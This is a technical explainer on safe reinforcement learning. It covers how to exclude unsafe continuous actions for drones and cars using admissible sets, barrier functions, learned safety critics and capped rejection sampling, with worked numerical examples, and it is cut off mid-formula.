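# Excluding unsafe actions in reinforcement learning by indicator constraints, rejection and importance sampling

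## What does it mean to exclude an action?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making sequences of decisions. A program, the agent, acts on its environment, observes the result and acts again. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as maximising the expected sum of rewards. The agent learns which actions earn high rewards largely by trying them, and some of the actions it tries will cause damage. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that deals with this problem. One of its simplest tools is to exclude bad actions outright. A check marks each action as allowed or forbidden, and the agent draws only from the allowed ones.

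When an agent has a small set of possible actions, excluding an action means removing it from that set. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a video game that removes the attack actions while no opponent is within reach. It describes this technique, called action masking, as close to standard for small action sets. Commands for robots, vehicles and drones are real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible actions and they cannot be listed individually. The forbidden ones fill whole regions of a space with several dimensions.

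### A drone with four motors

In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in simulation for the Crazyflie, a small drone with four propellers. At every time step the agent receives 17 numbers: three for the distance to the target position, four for the error in orientation, three for velocity, three for rotation and four for its last command. We call these numbers the state, *s*, although strictly they are an observation of the state, because the simulation adds sensor noise to most of them. The action, *a*, is a list of four numbers between −1 and 1, one per motor. Zero means the speed at which the drone hovers, −1 means half that speed and 1 means 1.5 times that speed.

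Direct motor control of this kind also works outside simulation. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) flew ten real quadrotors, weighing 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, with one small neural network that outputs low-level motor commands.

After each step the agent receives a reward, a number *r*(*s*, *a*) that scores what just happened. The Crazyflie earns a little for still being in the air and more for being near its target, level and slow, and it loses some for abrupt changes of command. The episode ends if it sinks to within 10 centimetres of the floor. The return is the sum of all rewards in an episode, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks distant ones:

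$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts it to raise the expected return. Many methods also estimate the value function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy. *Q* reflects delayed consequences that the immediate reward does not. For example, full throttle just below a ceiling may bring the drone closer to its target for one step but have a very low *Q*.

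If the drone had only ten possible commands, the agent could compare ten values of *Q* and take the best. With continuous commands, as the lecture notes in Harvard's *Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods* point out, even a near-perfect *Q* leaves the agent with an optimisation problem to solve before it can act: find the *a* that maximises *Q*(*s*, *a*). A common way round this is to train the policy itself as a probability distribution and sample actions from it. For continuous actions the usual choice, according to the tutorial OpenAI's *Part 1*, is a diagonal Gaussian:

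$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{4} \mathcal{N}\big(a_i;\ \mu_i(s),\ \sigma_i^2\big).$$

Here each motor has its own bell curve 𝒩. A neural network maps the state to the centre μ of each curve, and σ sets the width, which determines how much the agent experiments. "Diagonal" means that the agent draws the four commands independently given the state.

The height of a Gaussian curve is a probability density, not a probability. For a motor command with mean μ = 0.2 and standard deviation σ = 0.1, the density at the peak is about 4, whereas a probability can't exceed 1. The probability that the command falls within a range is the area under the curve over that range. This is about 68% for the range from 0.1 to 0.3, and zero for any single value. Training requires drawing actions and computing the logarithms of their densities, and excluding actions complicates both.

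A Gaussian's density also never reaches zero. Suppose commands above 0.5 are forbidden for this motor. That limit is three standard deviations above the centre, so only 0.13% of draws exceed it. But a drone that makes 50 decisions a second for ten minutes draws 30,000 times, and about 40 of those commands will be forbidden. Further training can move the curve away from the limit or make it narrower, but some probability will always remain above the limit unless the form of the distribution changes.

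### The admissible set and its indicator

The admissible set C(*s*) contains the actions the agent may take in state *s*. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) defines it by inequalities and equalities that an action must satisfy, such as *g*(*a*, *s*) ≤ 0, and requires that $a_t \in C(s_t)$ at every step *t*. Other papers call it the feasible, safe or relevant action set.

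For the drone, a rule might be that within a metre of the ground the combined speed of the motors must not drop below hovering level, which means *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄ ≥ 0. Setting all four motors to −0.3 is then forbidden near the ground but acceptable at ten metres, where the rule doesn't apply. One motor may run slowly as long as the others make up for it, so checking each motor separately cannot enforce the rule exactly.

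Stolz and colleagues encountered this coupling in a simplified quadrotor with two commands, where the difference between the commands turns the craft and their sum lifts it. When they described the admissible set by a separate range for each command, they often found no workable set. In their simulated quadrotor with four commands, the admissible set took up 25% of the action space on average. Some limits do not depend on the state. For example, they capped the combined size of a simulated walking robot's joint commands to imitate a battery with a maximum power output.

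The indicator turns the set into a function that a program can call:

$$\mathbf{1}_{C(s)}(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \in C(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses a function of this form that equals 1 only if a verification procedure has established that the action is safe. A 0 can therefore mean that the action is dangerous, or that it is harmless but the procedure could not prove it, so the agent may lose some good actions. An action assigned 1 is guaranteed to be safe, provided that the model used for verification covers how the real system can behave.

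We exclude actions by multiplying the policy's density by the indicator and rescaling what is left, which gives the truncated policy. For the earlier example of a single motor with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, forbidding commands above 0.3 sets their density to zero. The allowed commands held 84% of the probability, so their densities all grow by a factor of about 1.19, and the ratios between them stay the same.

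### Hard constraints and expected-cost constraints

The requirement that every action lie in C(*s*) is a hard constraint. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning works with something weaker, the constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the loop of states, actions and rewards.) The constrained version adds a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) alongside the reward and bounds the total cost in expectation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out both among seven common formulations. With discounting left out, the two conditions are:

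$$\text{expected total cost:}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d \qquad\qquad \text{hard:}\quad \mathbb{P}_\pi\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\big]=1 \ \text{ for every } t$$

Suppose that a command that would drive the drone into the ground costs 1, every other command costs 0, and the limit *d* is 0.1 per flight. A policy that gives one such command in every twenty flights has an expected cost of 0.05 per flight, so it satisfies the constraint even though it crashes the drone in one flight out of twenty. If the forbidden command earns reward, for example because diving is the fastest way to reach a low target, the best policy under the constraint uses the whole allowance and dives in one flight out of ten.

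The two kinds of constraint coincide when *d* = 0. Costs are never negative here, so the expected total can only stay within that limit if forbidden actions have probability zero. But a Gaussian policy cannot meet the limit if the forbidden region has any volume, for the reason given above.

Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, warn that many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes bound the expected cost without guaranteeing that each run stays safe. *SteinGate* (2026) also calls the expected-cost constraint insufficient for many safety-critical applications, and replaces it with a measure that can target rare, high-cost runs.

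A limit at every step is not necessarily a hard constraint either. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, set a threshold for each decision, so that a low-cost step cannot make up for a high-cost one. But the threshold applies to an action's average cost, and their algorithm may exceed it while it is still learning. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, are stricter. They call an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a violation, and they rule out such actions from the first episode. To do this, their agent has to know in advance some behaviour that is safe and which states each action could lead to.

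The weaker constraint is so popular largely because it doesn't need this prior knowledge. An agent can learn about expected costs from experience, without a model of the drone or its surroundings. The cost also has the same mathematical form as the return, so existing algorithms need only modest changes. A hard constraint needs an indicator that identifies unsafe actions before the agent takes them. I think the expected-cost version is often good enough for a simulated drone, since its crashes do no damage.

 

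### Penalising an action or moving it

Another way to handle a bad action is to allow it and subtract a penalty from the reward. The agent then avoids the action only if the penalty outweighs what the action gains. A penalty of 5 deters the agent from cutting a corner when that adds 3 points of return, but cutting another corner may add 12. Designers rarely know these gains beforehand. Making the penalty very large creates another problem, because a Gaussian policy is penalised for every sample beyond the limit. Training therefore moves the policy's mean well away from the limit, even when the best action is close to it.

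Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties to enforce non-negotiable requirements in deep learning generally. They argue that a penalty coefficient sets a rate of exchange between performance and the requirement, and only indirectly determines the level of compliance. Sometimes no coefficient gives the right answer. Their example is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, subject to sin *x* ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The solution is *x* = arcsin ε. Minimising cos *x* + *c* sin *x* instead gives *x* = π/2 for any *c* below 1, which breaks the limit, and *x* = 0 for any *c* above 1, which is more cautious than necessary. At *c* = 1, both of these values minimise the penalised objective, but arcsin ε still does not.

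Penalties can still be useful alongside a hard constraint. In experiments with a pendulum and a quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that training improved when they subtracted some reward each time the safety check intervened. The penalty only helped the agent learn, since the check already kept the system safe.

Projection moves a forbidden action to the nearest allowed one. This satisfies the hard constraint, but it distributes the probability differently from exclusion. For the single motor, 16% of draws exceed the limit of 0.3. Projection changes them all to exactly 0.3, so the agent gives that command 16% of the time. Exclusion spreads the 16% over all the allowed commands, in proportion to how likely they already were.

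### Sampling from one distribution to learn about another

When a filter is placed between the policy and the motors, we need to distinguish the distribution that generates candidate actions from the distribution of actions the drone executes. Often the data come from one and the question is about the other.

The same problem occurs in ordinary statistics. Suppose an engineer wants to know a drone's average battery use over a year in which half the days are windy, but has records of 90 calm flights and only 10 windy ones. An unweighted average would understate the effect of wind. Counting each windy flight nine times as much as a calm one gives the two kinds of weather equal weight and makes the estimate right on average. The estimate is still imprecise, because half its weight comes from only ten flights. If the engineer had no records of windy flights, weighting could not correct the average.

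In sampling terms, the recorded mix of flights is the proposal and the year's true mix is the target. For exclusion, the proposal is usually the unconstrained policy and the target is the truncated one. A Gaussian proposal gives some probability to every region of the action space, so it can produce admissible actions if the admissible set has any volume, though perhaps very rarely. But the truncated policy never produces forbidden actions, so no number of samples from it can show what a forbidden command would have done.

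The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution *q* is from a distribution *p*. Brahmanage and colleagues write it as $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}[\log q(a)-\log p(a)]$, the average log ratio of *q* to *p* over actions drawn from *q*. It is zero when the distributions are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value. It is infinite if *q* gives any probability to actions that *p* excludes.

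## How does the agent know which actions to exclude?

If a safety rule concerns the command itself, an engineer can write the indicator as a formula. But most safety rules concern states, such as hitting a wall, and an action may lead to such a state only seconds later. The indicator then depends on a prediction, which designers take from a model of the system if they have one and from the agent's own experience otherwise.

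### Limits on the command itself

Rules about commands give the most dependable indicators, because they need no prediction. A drone's battery, for example, can deliver only so much power. The power a propeller draws rises roughly with the cube of its speed, and on the Crazyflie the command *a*ᵢ sets a motor's speed to 1 + 0.5*a*ᵢ times hovering speed. A cap at twice the hovering power is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} (1 + 0.5\,a_i)^3 \le 8.$$

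Full throttle on all four motors gives 13.5, far over the cap. Two motors at full throttle and two at hovering speed give 8.75, which is still too much, but slowing the second pair to −0.5 brings the sum down to 7.6. This check takes almost no computation, and its result doesn't depend on the wind or the drone's position.

Engineers often use fixed limits for safety as well, by confining the agent to a narrow range of gentle commands. Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, warn that this can produce highly suboptimal policies. A speed limit low enough for a corridor, for instance, wastes time in an open field. They define the admissible set through the next state instead:

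$$C(s) = \{a : f(s,a) \in S\},$$

where *f* gives the state that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and *S* is a set of safe states. They assume that the designer knows C(*s*) everywhere. How useful this definition is depends on which states *S* contains.

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Suppose *S* contains every state in which no collision has happened yet. A car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s and chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. It can brake at 5 m/s², so its stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres.

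At 41 metres from the wall, no action causes a collision within the next 0.1 seconds, so the one-step check allows all of them, including coasting. If the car coasts for those 0.1 seconds, it travels 2 metres, and from 39 metres it hits the wall at 3.2 m/s even with full braking. The check keeps allowing full braking for another 3.3 seconds and rejects every action only when the car is about 20 centimetres from the wall.

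Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, distinguish between the safe set, which contains the states that violate no constraint now, and the feasible set, which contains the states from which a given policy never violates one. This check does not make that distinction. At 39 metres, the car's state is in the safe set but not in any policy's feasible set.

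The cure is to choose *S* so that the agent can always stay inside it. A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, at least one available action leads to another state in the set. For a car at distance *d* and speed *v*, such a set is

$$\{(d, v) : d \ge v^2/10\},$$

which contains every state with enough room to stop. Full braking reduces the distance and the stopping distance by the same amount, so it never takes the car out of the set. With this set as *S*, looking one step ahead is enough. At 41 metres and 20 m/s, the admissible actions for the next 0.1 seconds are those that brake at about 2.5 m/s² or harder, and coasting is out.

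Suttle and colleagues assume this property. They require C(*s*) to have at least some minimum volume in every state, so an action leading back into *S* always exists.

### Computing the set from known dynamics

Reachability analysis computes which states a system can reach or can still avoid. One version works backwards from the violations. It starts with all states that violate no constraint, then deletes every state from which all actions lead outside the set. Each pass may leave some remaining states with no action that stays inside the set, so the program repeats the deletion until nothing changes. The remaining states form the largest control invariant set. For the car at 20 m/s, the first pass deletes distances below about 2 metres. The boundary is at 17.5 metres after ten passes and at 40 metres after forty, where it stays.

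Hao and colleagues traced the boundary of the largest feasible set for a car that can only brake, without searching over actions. They simulated maximum braking from a dense grid of distances and speeds, and noted which starting states avoided a collision. This works because if full braking cannot prevent a collision, braking less hard cannot either. A drone can climb, turn or slow down, so the program has to search over actions in every state. The grid also becomes too large: with 100 values per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 cells, but the twelve variables that describe a quadrotor's position, orientation and motion would need 10²⁴. Engineers therefore simplify the model or settle for a smaller set that they can describe by a formula.

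The result also depends on the model being right. On a wet road the same car might brake at only 4 m/s² and need 50 metres to stop. To allow for this, the designer states a range for the braking force, and the computation keeps a state only if some action works throughout that range. The guarantee then holds on wet roads, but the car has to slow down earlier on dry ones.

A control barrier function is a way of describing an invariant set by a formula. It is a function *h*(*s*) that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. An action is admissible if it doesn't use up the remaining margin too fast:

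$$h\big(f(s,a)\big) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

If *h* starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. For the car, *h* = *d* − *v*²/10 is the distance left over after stopping. Coasting at 20 m/s reduces *h* by 2 metres per step, so the rule permits it as long as *h* is at least 2/α. With α = 1 the car may coast until it is 42 metres from the wall, and with α = 0.1 only until it is 60 metres away. A small α therefore makes the car brake earlier and more gently, and leaves some room for errors in the model.

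Evaluating the rule takes one short calculation per action, but finding *h* is difficult. A valid barrier function must leave at least one admissible action in every state where *h* is not negative. The distance *d* does not meet this requirement because it ignores the limits of the brakes. With *h* = *d* and α = 0.1, a car at 20 metres and 20 m/s may coast for one step. In the next step the rule requires an average speed of at most 18 m/s, but the brakes can only reduce it to 19.5, so no action is admissible. Suttle and colleagues used barrier functions to define the admissible commands for a simulated pendulum and for a quadcopter flying around obstacles.

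### When no action is admissible

With an exact model and a control invariant set, an agent that starts inside the set always has an admissible action. In practice, a gust of wind, a sensor error or a badly chosen barrier function can leave it without one. The admissible mass Z(*s*) is then zero, so the truncated policy doesn't exist, because rescaling would divide by zero. A program that resamples until an action passes will run forever. The designer has to specify in advance what happens in this case.

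When every action is unsafe, the simplest rule is to take the least bad one. For the car at 39 metres, full braking reduces the impact speed from 20 m/s to 3.2 m/s. The rule requires a measure of how bad each action is, such as the value of *h* it leads to, because an indicator is 0 for all of them.

Another option is to train a separate recovery policy as a backup before the agent starts on its task, as Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) do in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. First, a random policy explores, and its experience trains a safety critic, which estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation later. The recovery policy then learns to choose actions with low estimates. During the task, if the critic's estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the agent executes the recovery policy's action instead. The agent does this at the first rejection, without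 searching for another admissible action, so the program never has to establish that none exists.

The recovery policy can also work against the task. If an obstacle lies between a robot and its target, the task policy drives the robot forward and the recovery policy drives it back. Wang and colleagues found that the robot could get stuck moving back and forth at the edge of the risky zone, even after training had converged. They added a reward for proposing actions close to the recovery action when the risk is high, which significantly reduced violations.

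### Learning the indicator from failures

A designer can turn a safety critic into an indicator by choosing a threshold ε and admitting only actions for which the critic's estimate is at most ε. This needs no model of the dynamics, but the agent has to experience failures to learn what causes them.

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start with only a signal that equals 1 when a catastrophic failure occurs and 0 otherwise. They train a critic to overestimate the risk of failure. The training fits the critic to the observed failures, but it also raises the risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. Actions the agent might take but has not tried therefore look riskier than the data alone would suggest.

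At each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and executes it if the estimate for that action is at most ε; otherwise, it draws again. In practice, the agent draws 100 actions and executes the one with the lowest estimate, even if that estimate exceeds ε. The agent therefore always has an action to execute, but it no longer samples from the truncated policy.

The threshold changes after every round of training:

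$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - F),$$

where χ is the failure rate that the designer tolerates and *F* is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, a tolerated rate of 3% and an actual rate of 1%, ε is 0.0002. If the actual rate rises to 5%, ε becomes −0.0002. No probability is negative, so a critic that outputs proper probabilities would then reject everything, and the agent would always fall back on the lowest estimate.

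The tests used five simulated tasks. In two, a point-shaped robot or a car had to cross a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, either without toppling it or without leaving a marked area. In the last, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The comparison methods included ordinary reinforcement learning, a penalty of 10 for each failure, and a safety critic built from 20 networks without the cautious training. The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards.

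Even with χ set to zero, the agents failed often early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a high-probability bound on the failure rate, but they acknowledge that stopping after 100 draws breaks the guarantee in this early phase. Falling over for 500 episodes could wreck a real robot, though it does little harm in simulation. In the car task, starting with 1,000 examples that people had labelled as safe or unsafe reduced the failures considerably.

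A learned critic also depends on the policy whose experience trained it. Suppose the policy driving a car never brakes harder than 3 m/s². It needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so a critic trained on its crashes will classify every action at 50 metres as unsafe, although braking harder would stop the car in time. The critic will exclude such safe actions until the policy improves and the critic has learned from the new experience.

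### Keeping violations in the data

As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations from which the critic can learn to recognise them. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. Their experiments use training batches of 256 samples. If 1% of the data are violations, a batch contains two or three on average. If only 0.01% are, about one batch in 39 contains any. The critic then gets worse, the policy starts to make mistakes again, and violations return in bursts.

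Their critic estimates the average of γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps until the first violation. The value is 1 for an immediate violation and approaches 0 for a distant one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the bound on the relative error of this estimate grows as the policy becomes safer, because the time until a violation becomes more variable.

The threshold on this critic is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.97, so a violation that is certain to happen goes undetected if it is at least 76 steps away. The doomed car at 39 metres would hit the wall after 34 steps of full braking, so its value is about 0.36, which is above the threshold. In tests on eight tasks, lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced violations further but cut the average return by about 6%.

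To keep violations in the data, FDPI trains a second policy to violate the constraints. When more than 95% of recent samples look feasible, this policy collects half of the new data, while the total number of samples stays the same. In a navigation task, the main policy steers around the hazards and the second one goes straight through them.

The extra data are unrepresentative, since the main policy would rarely act this way. The method therefore gives each sample from the second policy an importance weight. This is the probability that the main policy would have chosen the same actions up to that point, divided by the probability under the second policy:

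$$w_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{main}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{second}}(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

If the main policy is half as likely as the other policy to choose each of ten successive actions, the weight is 1/1,024 and the sample hardly counts. To prevent this, the training limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in both directions. When Yang and colleagues doubled that limit, average violations rose twentyfold, largely because of one task in which a car pushes a box.

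In most of the 14 simulated tasks, the share of violations in the data was about ten times higher with the second policy than without it. The results for six tasks, averaged over the last tenth of training, were as follows:

| Task | Violating steps per episode, without second policy | With second policy | Return, without | Return, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot reaching a goal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
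| Point robot pushing a box | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Hopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |
| Walker | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |

The improvement in the goal task is clear. In the pushing task, the five training runs differed so much that the gain may be due to chance.

FDPI uses the indicator during training to decide whether an action should count towards a higher return or a lower risk. It does not filter actions while the robot is moving. It is meant for simulators, where the second policy's violations do no damage, so a drone that learns in the air can't use it without changes.

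### Testing a whole policy in many possible worlds

A learned model of the dynamics lets the agent test a policy before running it, but a wrong model can make an unsafe policy look safe. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore sample many models of the dynamics, rather than sampling actions, and test each policy in them.

The algorithm starts with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. It samples several complete versions of the dynamics from this model. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose expected total cost stays below the limit by a margin in every version. It also requires the policy to visit states where the model is still uncertain, as long as a safe policy can reach them. The new data then narrow the range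 of plausible dynamics, and the algorithm clips every version to that range.

Suppose three versions of the car can brake at 4, 4.5 and 5 m/s². From 20 m/s, they need 50, 44.4 and 40 metres to stop. A policy that starts braking at 45 metres is safe in the average model but crashes in the first version. The algorithm therefore rejects it, which prevents an accident if the real car can brake at only 4 m/s².

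The guarantee depends on at least one sampled version being close to the truth. If each version has a 1% chance of being close enough, 299 are needed for 95% confidence that at least one is. The chance per version can shrink exponentially as the number of state variables grows. Vignola and colleagues used 30 versions, which would give the same confidence only if the chance per version were about 10%. In their main tests, on a pendulum and a cart-pole, they also drew a fresh prediction at each simulated step, which takes less computation but is not covered by their proof. The agent still met the safety limit in every episode. When they checked policies only against the average model, the agent exceeded the limit in both tasks.

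They replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks for a remote-controlled race car, but have no guarantee for these networks. They first trained the networks on 25,000 transitions collected by a safe but slow policy. Over 75 further episodes, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its cost limit. The cost was the energy lost in collisions with a tyre barrier. The limit allowed light contact and applied to the expected cost, so it was not a hard constraint.

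The method also needs at least one policy that is safe under all the dynamics the designer initially considers possible. Without one, the agent would have no safe way to collect its first data.

### How errors in the indicator add up

An indicator with a low error rate can still let through many unsafe actions. Suppose 99% of the actions a policy proposes are unsafe, and a critic accepts every safe action but also 1% of the unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, the critic accepts all 100 safe actions and 99 of the 9,900 unsafe ones, so about half of the accepted actions are unsafe.

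In general, let *Z* be the share of proposals that are truly safe, *f* the share of unsafe proposals that pass and *p* the share of safe proposals that pass. Then

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{(1-Z)\,f}{(1-Z)\,f + Z\,p}.$$

With the same critic, 1% of accepted actions are unsafe when half of the proposals are safe, 8% when a tenth are safe, and 91% when only one in a thousand is safe. To keep the unsafe share at 1% when 99% of proposals are unsafe, the critic must accept no more than about one in 10,000 unsafe actions.

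A stricter threshold helps only if it removes a larger fraction of unsafe actions than of safe ones. If it halves both *f* and *p*, the agent rejects more proposals, but the unsafe share of accepted actions stays the same. Getting the policy to propose a larger share of safe actions often helps more than tightening the threshold.

The critic's errors tend to occur together, but the calculation treats them as independent. Hao and colleagues also trained a network to find the boundary in their braking task. Its estimate was close to the true boundary over most of the state space, but less accurate in regions the agent had seldom explored. A drone that enters such a region stays there for many decisions, and the critic may fail to exclude the same kind of unsafe action each time.

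Choosing the accepted action with the highest estimated return can make an unsafe action more likely. Forbidden actions often have high estimated returns, like the drone's dive towards a low target. The estimates of *Q* are also less reliable for actions that the agent seldom executes, and taking the maximum favours actions whose values are overestimated. If crashes carry a large penalty and the agent has experienced enough of them, *Q* will be low for the actions that cause them, which reduces the risk.

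Suppose half of the accepted unsafe actions have a higher estimated return than any safe action. If half of all accepted actions are unsafe, then a quarter of all accepted actions rank above every safe one. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated return from ten accepted actions will then choose an unsafe one at least 94% of the time, since 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94. Even when only 1% of accepted actions are unsafe, picking the highest-ranked of 100 gives an unsafe action at least 39% of the time, compared with 1% for picking one at random.

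## How does rejection sampling pick an admissible action, and when does it stall?

An indicator classifies one action at a time, but the agent has to choose from all the admissible ones. Rejection sampling is the simplest way to make that choice. The agent draws an action from its unconstrained policy, checks it with the indicator, and draws again if the check fails. It executes the first action that passes.

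The executed actions should follow the truncated policy:

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \frac{\mathbf{1}_{C(s)}(a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \int_{C(s)} \pi(a \mid s)\,da.$$

The admissible mass Z(*s*) is the probability that a single draw from the policy is admissible. For the motor with μ = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.3, it is 0.84, from a table of the normal distribution. For four coupled motor commands, it is an integral over a four-dimensional region and usually has no formula, but rejection sampling doesn't need one.

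### Why the first admissible draw has the right distribution

Take any set *B* of admissible actions, such as the motor commands between 0.1 and 0.2, and write π(*B*) for the probability that one draw falls in *B*. The agent executes an action from *B* on draw *n* if the first *n* − 1 draws fail and draw *n* falls in *B*. The draws are independent, so this has probability (1 − Z)ⁿ⁻¹π(*B*). Adding up over all *n* gives

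$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (1-Z)^{n-1}\,\pi(B) = \frac{\pi(B)}{Z},$$

which is the probability that the truncated policy gives to *B*. The range from 0.1 to 0.2 receives 34% of the motor's draws, for example, and 34/84, or about 41%, of its executed commands. Z appears in the result, but the program never computes it.

The proof requires the agent to take the first admissible draw. If the agent instead collects many admissible draws and executes the one with the highest *Q*, its actions follow a different distribution.

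### How long the agent waits

Let *m* be the mean number of draws. The agent makes one draw, which fails with probability 1 − Z, and after a failure it needs *m* more draws on average. So *m* = 1 + (1 − Z)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/Z. The probability that *N* draws all fail is (1 − Z)ᴺ.

Suppose a policy draws a single command from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only commands below some limit are admissible:

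| Admissible commands | Z | Mean number of draws | 10 draws all fail | 100 draws all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* ≤ 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% | practically never |
| *a* ≤ −1 | 0.159 | 6.3 | 18% | 3 in 100 million |
| *a* ≤ −2 | 0.023 | 44 | 79% | 10% |
| *a* ≤ −3 | 0.00135 | 741 | 99% | 87% |

Moving the limit from −1 to −2 makes the mean wait seven times longer, and moving it from −2 to −3 makes it another 17 times longer. Failed draws don't reduce the expected number still needed. After 700 failures with the limit at −3, the agent still needs 741 more draws on average.

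A drone that makes 50 decisions a second has 20 milliseconds for each. If drawing and checking an action takes 10 microseconds, it can try 2,000 actions per decision. With the limit at −1, this is far more than it needs. With the limit at −3, all 2,000 draws fail in 6.7% of decisions, so the drone misses its deadline about three times a second. Checking many draws in parallel helps, but no number of draws guarantees an admissible action. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, object to rejection sampling because it offers no guarantee on computation time and gets stuck in extreme cases.

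Z can be small because the admissible set is small, as when a drone has to fit through a narrow gap. It can also be small because the policy is aimed at the wrong place. The commands below −3 form an infinitely long range, but the policy rarely draws from it. Retraining can move the policy towards the range. In the gap, the policy also has to become narrower, which leaves it less room to experiment. (Z also tends to shrink as the number of action dimensions grows.)

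### Stopping after a fixed number of draws

A real controller therefore needs a cap on the number of draws and a fallback action for when it reaches the cap. With a cap of *N*, the sum in the proof stops after *N* terms, and the probability of executing an action from *B* by an accepted draw becomes

$$\big[1-(1-Z)^N\big]\,\frac{\pi(B)}{Z}.$$

The accepted actions still follow the truncated policy exactly. All the bias comes from the fallback, which the agent executes with probability (1 − Z)ᴺ. With the limit and fallback both at −1 and a cap of ten draws, the agent uses the fallback in 18% of decisions, and the average command moves from −1.53 to −1.43. With the limit and fallback both at −3 and the same cap, it uses the fallback in 99% of decisions, so the policy has almost no influence on what the agent does.

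Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, use a capped sampler for actions that are texts, such as headlines or supportive messages. Their program picks a style, then draws texts from an existing system until one has that style. If it reaches the cap on draws, it draws once more and uses that text, whatever its style. They prove that if outcomes lie between −*B* and *B*, the cap changes the average outcome by at most 2*B* times the average probability of reaching it.

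A headline in the wrong style only lowers performance somewhat, but the same fallback would be dangerous on a robot. With the limit at −1 and a cap of ten draws, the extra draw would send the robot a forbidden command in 15% of decisions. A robot's fallback must itself be admissible, like full braking for a car that still has room to stop. Schweisthal and colleagues also keep the mean wait below a chosen bound by ruling out styles the system rarely produces. A robot can't do this, because its situation determines which actions are admissible.

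Fallbacks can be common. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) applies capped rejection to text generation, where a language model proposes the next piece of text and a second model's score sets the probability of accepting it. The paper reports that the program reached its fallback in about 46% of steps at one setting, and in up to 71% when the scores had much more influence.

Stolz and colleagues measured sampling times for thousands of random admissible sets in two to six dimensions. Pure rejection sampling was often fast, but some cases took far longer. They removed these outliers by stopping after 100 failed draws and switching to hit-and-run, a random walk inside the admissible set. The walk needs a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For non-convex sets, they recommend capping the number of draws and then using a fallback action known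 to be admissible, though they note that this introduces a bias.

### Drawing from a better proposal

The agent doesn't have to draw from the policy to get samples from the truncated policy. It can draw from another proposal *g*, as long as it corrects for the difference by accepting an action *a* only with probability

$$\frac{\pi_C(a \mid s)}{M\,g(a)},$$

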